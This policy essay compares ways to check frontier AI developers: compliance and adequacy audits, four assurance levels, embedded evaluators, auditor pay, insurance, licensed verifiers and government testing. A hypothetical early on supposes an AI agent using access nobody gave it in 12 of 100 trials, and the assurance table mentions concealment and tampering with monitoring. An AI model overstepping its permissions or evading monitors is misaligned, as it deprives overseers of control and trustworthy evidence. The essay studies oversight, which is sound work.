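Requiring an audit brings in an outside reviewer, but the auditor may check the company against the wrong criteria. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a compliance review, which checks whether a company follows its framework, from an adequacy review, which checks whether the framework is good enough.

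Imagine a developer whose framework makes 40 promises about biological weapons and hacking. The company also uses its model as an agent on its own systems, but the framework doesn't mention the danger that the agent might use access nobody gave it. An auditor turns the 40 promises into a checklist, interviews staff and examines records. The developer kept 39 of the promises and was a week late with the other, so the auditor reports substantial compliance. Here is what different checks would have found:

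| Check | What the checker examines | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance audit | The 40 promises | Pass |
| Repeat of the developer's tests | Its biology and hacking scores | Scores confirmed |
| Adequacy review | Whether the framework covers the model's main dangers | One danger missing |
| Test for the missing danger | The model, working as an agent | Uses unauthorised access in 12 of 100 trials |

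The auditor did nothing wrong, and twice as much time wouldn't have changed the result. If assurance is the quality of the report multiplied by the amount of checking, a danger that the report leaves out gets no assurance, however much checking follows. The clean audit may even make matters worse, because it can reassure a customer who was unsure about the company. Homewood and colleagues list a false sense of security among the risks of such reviews.

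The developer also has little reason to add missing dangers to its commitments, since a new promise would give next year's auditor something to find fault with. Someone else has to supply the list of dangers. Lawmakers could do this, or an auditor with the authority to judge whether the commitments are adequate.

A compliance review can also be very shallow, and a company could still truthfully call it independent. In the "minimalist" version that Homewood and colleagues describe, an accounting firm looks at public documents and organisation charts, and the company announces that a review took place but delays no launch, whatever the firm finds. In their "comprehensive" version, the reviewers also include technical experts and have access to monitoring systems and code, and the company delays some actions until it complies in key areas.

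### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state how deep they went, using four AI Assurance Levels:

| Level | Time and access | Example of a conclusion | What could still escape the auditor | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to the model and some internal documents | Three weeks of tests found no evidence that the system reliably helps with new kinds of cyberattack | Abilities that take skill to elicit; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
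| 2, moderate | Months; logs, internal documents, staff interviews and partial access to the model's workings | The auditor reproduced the company's tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure | Problems outside the sample; long-running concealment | $1 million or more |
| 3, high | Several years; full access to all models and continuous monitoring | The company has no undisclosed training runs above an agreed size | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
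| 4, very high | Permanent; checks on the hardware and unannounced inspections | The company is keeping to agreed restrictions even if it is trying to cheat | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

The cost estimates are very uncertain. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues recommended level 1 for all frontier developers and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. They thought the top two levels might become possible in 2027 if investment began soon. Level 4 resembles inspections under an arms-control treaty, and they suggested that the United States and China might one day need it to verify an agreement on AI safety.

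The step from level 1 to level 2 matters most for self-reports. At level 1, auditors run some tests of their own but accept most of what the company tells them, so they barely check its report. At level 2, they rerun a sample of the company's tests, which can reveal that it published only the favourable results. A more detailed report then gives auditors more to rerun, so detailed reporting and auditing complement each other. SecureBio's four days with Astra were too short even for level 1, though SecureBio tested a narrower question than an audit would.

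A large developer can probably afford a level 2 audit, which might cost less than the AI that some OpenAI researchers each use in a year. Staff are scarcer than money. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people worldwide, including those at government institutes, work full-time on outside safety assessments of frontier AI.

An assurance level also describes how thorough an audit is, not how many risks it covers. The developer that left a danger out of its framework could buy a level 2 audit of its biology tests and pass. To prevent this, Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors cover misuse, unintended behaviour, information security and wider social effects, even if the company's own framework doesn't. They also warn that an auditor could examine a well-behaved public product while the company runs a riskier model internally.

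Under the proposal, each certificate would state the conditions it depends on and expire automatically when they change, because a new tool or a relaxed filter can make last month's conclusion wrong. An annual audit like the one in Illinois could be out of date for most of the year.

The strongest reason for doubt is that customers may remember that a developer was audited but not at what level. Developers would then buy the cheapest level that earned the "audited" label. Detailed standards would make that harder, but Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that rigid standards can turn into box-ticking, while loose ones let companies look for an auditor who will give a favorable opinion. The PCAOB-style inspections they propose would help, but such inspections haven't prevented inadequate audits in accounting.

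### Evaluators inside the company

Embedded assessments deal with dangers that testers can't see from outside, especially those from models that only the developer uses. METR carried out pilots at Anthropic and, together with Redwood Research, at OpenAI during 2026. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, identify seven questions that a developer and its evaluators have to settle, and recommend an answer to each:

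| Question | Main options | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| What do evaluators examine? | Monitoring of internal agents, limits on what those agents can do, whether models behave as intended | All three, as a minimum |
| How do they gather information? | Systems, staff, documents | All three, with the access of staff who do similar work |
| How long do they stay? | Fixed, flexible, continuous | Continuous |
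| When do assessments happen? | On request, on a schedule, after an event, unannounced | Continuously, with extra investigations after serious incidents or changes |
| What terms apply? | Access, security, independence, legal protection | Agree on all of them before starting |
| What does the public learn? | Nothing, that a review happened, a summary, a detailed report | A detailed report at least every quarter |
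| Who hears about serious problems? | Nobody in particular, a senior employee, the board, a government body | A senior employee, then the board; later, a government body too |

Under these recommendations, the developer could redact sensitive details but could not redact findings just because it disliked them, and evaluators would state whether any redaction affected their conclusions. The developer would also have to publish which recommendations it accepted and report on its progress. The public could then compare the developer's promises with an outsider's account every three months, which is also how often SB 53 normally requires a summary of internal risks.

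Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers could save effort by using evidence from the assessment in those legal reports. This is slightly worrying because if a company bases its report on the evaluators' evidence, the two will tend to agree even where the evaluators are wrong.

Continuous assessment takes many people. If each of five developers hosted two teams of six, like METR's at Anthropic, the work would need 60 people, more than METR's whole staff. Charnock and colleagues expect that evaluators may have to move staff from pre-release tests and research, so embedded assessments could displace other outside checks until more people enter the field.

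They also bring outsiders close to valuable secrets. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that counted 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. Reuters reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have discussed measures that include having employees observe the evaluators and barring evaluators from working at two labs at the same time. Being observed might discourage staff from speaking freely, and barring evaluators from working at two labs would worsen the shortage of people. Restricted rooms, company laptops and a waiting period before an evaluator can join a competitor seem less harmful, and other industries use all of them.

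Developers' lawyers also worry that evaluators' notes may end up in court, as a forensic report on a data breach at Capital One did. While assessments are voluntary, a developer that invites evaluators in takes on a risk that its competitors can avoid by refusing. One possible concession is an exit clause, which lets the developer block publication of the findings. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that this might attract more developers, but recommend against it. They are probably right, since a company with such a clause could host four assessments and publish only the three that went well, much as drug companies left failed antidepressant trials out of the journals. If a developer insists on an exit clause, the public should at least be told that the assessment took place, so that they know how many reports are missing.

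The longer evaluators stay with a company, the more they learn, but they may also come to sympathise with it. AI evaluators need the developer's permission to return, unlike the resident inspectors whom American nuclear regulators keep at every plant, at least two at each, who work for the government. Anthropic told Reuters that it reserves the right to approve reports by evaluation firms it hasn't worked with before. It wants time to establish a working relationship, which is understandable, but a new firm may learn to be agreeable before it is free to report independently.

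### Separating the auditor's pay from the developer

Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* mentions an open letter in which evaluators argue that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the developers they assess. Accenture has such business with Anthropic. Banning these ties would help, but an auditor would still want the client to hire it again, as in Gujarat.

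Accountants sometimes consider a firm's independence threatened if one client provides more than 10 or 15 percent of its fees. That limit would be hard to apply to firms that audit only frontier AI developers, since a firm with five equal clients would get 20 percent of its fees from each. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a higher limit might be necessary, or that auditors could take on other kinds of client.

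A pooled fee would avoid the problem. Developers would pay a levy, and a regulator or independent body would use it to hire auditors. If the companies had a combined revenue of $100 billion, a levy of 0.01 percent would raise $10 million, enough for about ten level 2 audits at the lower end of the estimate. That body would need enough expertise to avoid simply picking the lowest bidder. Brundage and colleagues don't recommend a particular way to pay for most audits because there is so little evidence, but at level 3 and above they would require money from a source other than the developer.

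Random assignment would remove the remaining choice, but it would also weaken competition, which is Scholl's objection. A body could preserve some competition by drawing only from auditors qualified for the task and giving the better ones a higher chance of selection. But a lottery wouldn't change much for a question about biology, where perhaps two or three teams are qualified.

Neither reform deals with access, and even METR depends on developers for it. A pooled fee would work much better alongside a legal right to examine models and records, since otherwise a developer could keep out an auditor it hadn't chosen.

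### Making insurers want the truth

*Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an essay published by AI Frontiers and the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), instead proposes requiring developers to carry liability insurance, so that the insurer assessing a developer would have its own money at stake.

Suppose a developer must carry $1 billion of insurance, and the chance of a claim for the full amount is 3 percent a year. A lenient auditor puts it at 1 percent. If the insurer accepts that estimate, it will charge about $10 million a year but pay out an average of $30 million, so the bad audit costs it $20 million a year. The insurer would therefore be willing to spend $1 million on a better audit. The developer benefits from the lenient estimate, but it could also get a lower premium by making claims specific enough for the insurer to verify. In this way, the developer's report and the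 insurer's check are complements.

Ordinary commercial AI shows some sign of this. Transformer's *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure* describes smaller vendors that buy insurance to win business contracts and have to adopt the safeguards their insurers require. But the article acknowledges that insurers can't do this well for frontier AI until someone can model the risks.

Insurance is also a weaker check on catastrophic risks, because the insurer pays only up to the policy's limit. Suppose a disaster would cost $100 billion and the policy covers $1 billion. A safeguard that cuts the yearly chance of disaster from 1 percent to 0.5 percent saves society an average of $500 million a year, but saves the insurer only $5 million. If the safeguard costs $50 million a year, a lower premium won't pay for it. The developer would in principle owe the rest of the damages, but it couldn't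 pay them after going bankrupt.

Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, told the state's advisers that insurance probably wouldn't work without liability, because a company that never has to pay for the harm it causes has nothing to insure against.

Perhaps the biggest difficulty is that insurers lack information. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* reports that insurers can't see which models their customers use or whether those customers have the controls they claim. Cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, and insurers never developed a way to verify such claims. Insurers without access to this information would probably fall back on questionnaires, which are also self-reports. A post from the Institute for Law & AI raises the same worry, that verification for insurers may become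 box-ticking. Its author works for a company that sells help with pricing AI risk, so the concern isn't limited to opponents of insurance.

Trout (2024) proposes a compulsory government programme to cover disasters too large for private insurers. Developers would pay a fee for each large training run, which would fund safety research and independent modelling of the risks. Trout suggests basing the fee on how much computing power the run effectively uses. This would be simple to administer and hard to dispute, but a careful developer would pay as much as a careless one for the same run. The fee would raise money for outside expertise without giving developers a reason to have their own safeguards checked.

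### The dispute over licensed private verifiers

Some proposals in the United States combine private auditors with public standards. In 2023 Gillian Hadfield, now at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark of Anthropic proposed that the government set the safety outcomes it wants and license private regulators to achieve them. Fathom, a nonprofit, promotes a similar model with competing "independent verification organizations". According to AI Frontiers, Connecticut has enacted a pilot with up to five of these organizations, whose certification will help a company in court but not fully protect it. A similar bill in California, SB 813, failed this year.

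Supporters of private verification argue that legislators understand frontier models less well than developers do and can't rewrite the rules every few months, whereas private verifiers could update their methods much faster. Fathom (2026) praised the proposed FRONTIER Act for setting one public standard, adequate mitigation of catastrophic risk, and letting verifiers compete over how to test for it. The government could revoke the licence of a verifier whose work proved unreliable.

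*National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, by the commentator amuse, describes the version of the bill introduced in July. Large developers would undergo an annual audit of compliance with their own frameworks. Those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in recent AI spending would also need a licensed verifier to judge whether the framework, if followed, keeps catastrophic risk acceptable. The auditor in the earlier example couldn't make that second judgement. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that OpenAI supports this part of the bill, though not the whole bill.

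The Washington Examiner opinion piece *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* goes further and calls verification a "crash test" of the products themselves. However, a verifier that judged only a developer's framework could approve an excellent document without finding out how the model behaves. Another supporter, writing in Fortune (2026), correctly points out that Boeing doesn't decide alone whether its planes are ready to fly, but Boeing's employees made most of the findings on the 737 MAX.

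Scholl and AI Frontiers object to the market itself, because developers would choose and pay their verifiers. Scholl expects verifiers to offer the minimum that the government allows and compete on speed and price, as credit-rating agencies did before 2008. Fathom might answer that a lenient verifier would lose its licence. Suppose the licence is worth $20 million, and a client worth $2 million a year will leave if the verifier is strict. Leniency is then profitable unless the chance of exposure is at least 10 percent a year. If only a catastrophe would expose it, the chance might be 1 percent, and the verifier would make more money by being lenient and keeping the client.

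Scholl doubts that customers will reward strict verifiers. The buyer of a building doesn't want it to burn down, but the buyer of an AI system bears only a small part of the risk it creates and may prefer a verifier who interferes less. Scholl also notes that Fathom's version drops Hadfield and Clark's idea of letting private regulators impose serious penalties. Under Fathom's plan, a verifier's main sanction is to refuse certification, which may lose it the client.

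The legal protection developers get in return for certification also matters. At a 2026 event summarised in Digital Watch's *Who Watches the Watchers Building Trust in AI Governance*, a Fathom speaker proposed that courts should presume a certified company had met a heightened standard of care unless someone proved otherwise. This is a fair reward if the verification is thorough, but otherwise it weakens lawsuits, which outsiders can use to obtain internal records. Brundage and colleagues warn that a broad liability shield in exchange for a shallow audit would leave almost everyone worse off.

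TechNet, a trade group for technology companies, raises a different objection, that auditors would have to make subjective judgments because there are no national standards. It is largely right about the lack of standards. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, find no stable scientific consensus on how to manage frontier AI risks and note that most AI standards predate frontier models. Two competent verifiers could disagree about the same company, so it might face a costly delay because of one team's opinion.

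But the developer's judgement is no less subjective, as OpenAI's choice of thresholds for Astra showed. An auditor who checks only compliance with the framework can avoid most subjective judgement, but will miss dangers that the framework omits. A better response is to make the judgements comparable, for instance by giving two verifiers the same evidence and publishing how often they agree. A national standard for acceptable risk would help too, though the revised FRONTIER Act wouldn't set a binding one.

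### Testing by government bodies

Representative Josh Gottheimer doesn't think audits by third parties are sufficient by themselves, and would make developers submit their most advanced models to the government for review. A government tester doesn't need the developer's business and can use classified knowledge about weapons. But unless it has a legal right of access, it still needs the developer's goodwill and has some of the same problems as METR. The UK's AI Security Institute, for example, couldn't properly test the final version of GPT-5.5.

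The British institute has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, according to Brundage and colleagues, while its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has far less. Governments would find it difficult to match the pay at AI companies. A government that promised to review every model without hiring enough people could end up like the FAA, with the company's employees doing most of the government's review work.

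Governments have conflicts of interest as well. They buy AI for their armed forces and want domestic companies to beat foreign ones, so an agency may be under pressure to approve a model quickly. Most also publish little about their tests. Brundage and colleagues propose letting several governments appoint the board of the body that inspects auditors. That might make the body harder for any one government to control.

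Public ownership doesn't improve the science of testing either. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very hard to ensure test results reveal much about a model outside the specific settings of the test. A government certificate could give people more confidence than the tests justify, particularly if they read it as an official statement that the model is safe.

A smaller public role might be easier to staff. Each year, a government team with the power to demand transcripts and query the models could pick a fifth of private verifiers' conclusions at random and repeat the work. If it caught every lenient verifier it checked, the chance of exposure in the earlier example would rise from about 1 percent to about 20 percent, and verifiers would no longer gain from leniency. Catching half of them would be just enough to have that effect. The team would also build the expertise that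 a regulator loses when it only reads reports. Specific, dated claims from developers would make each check quicker.
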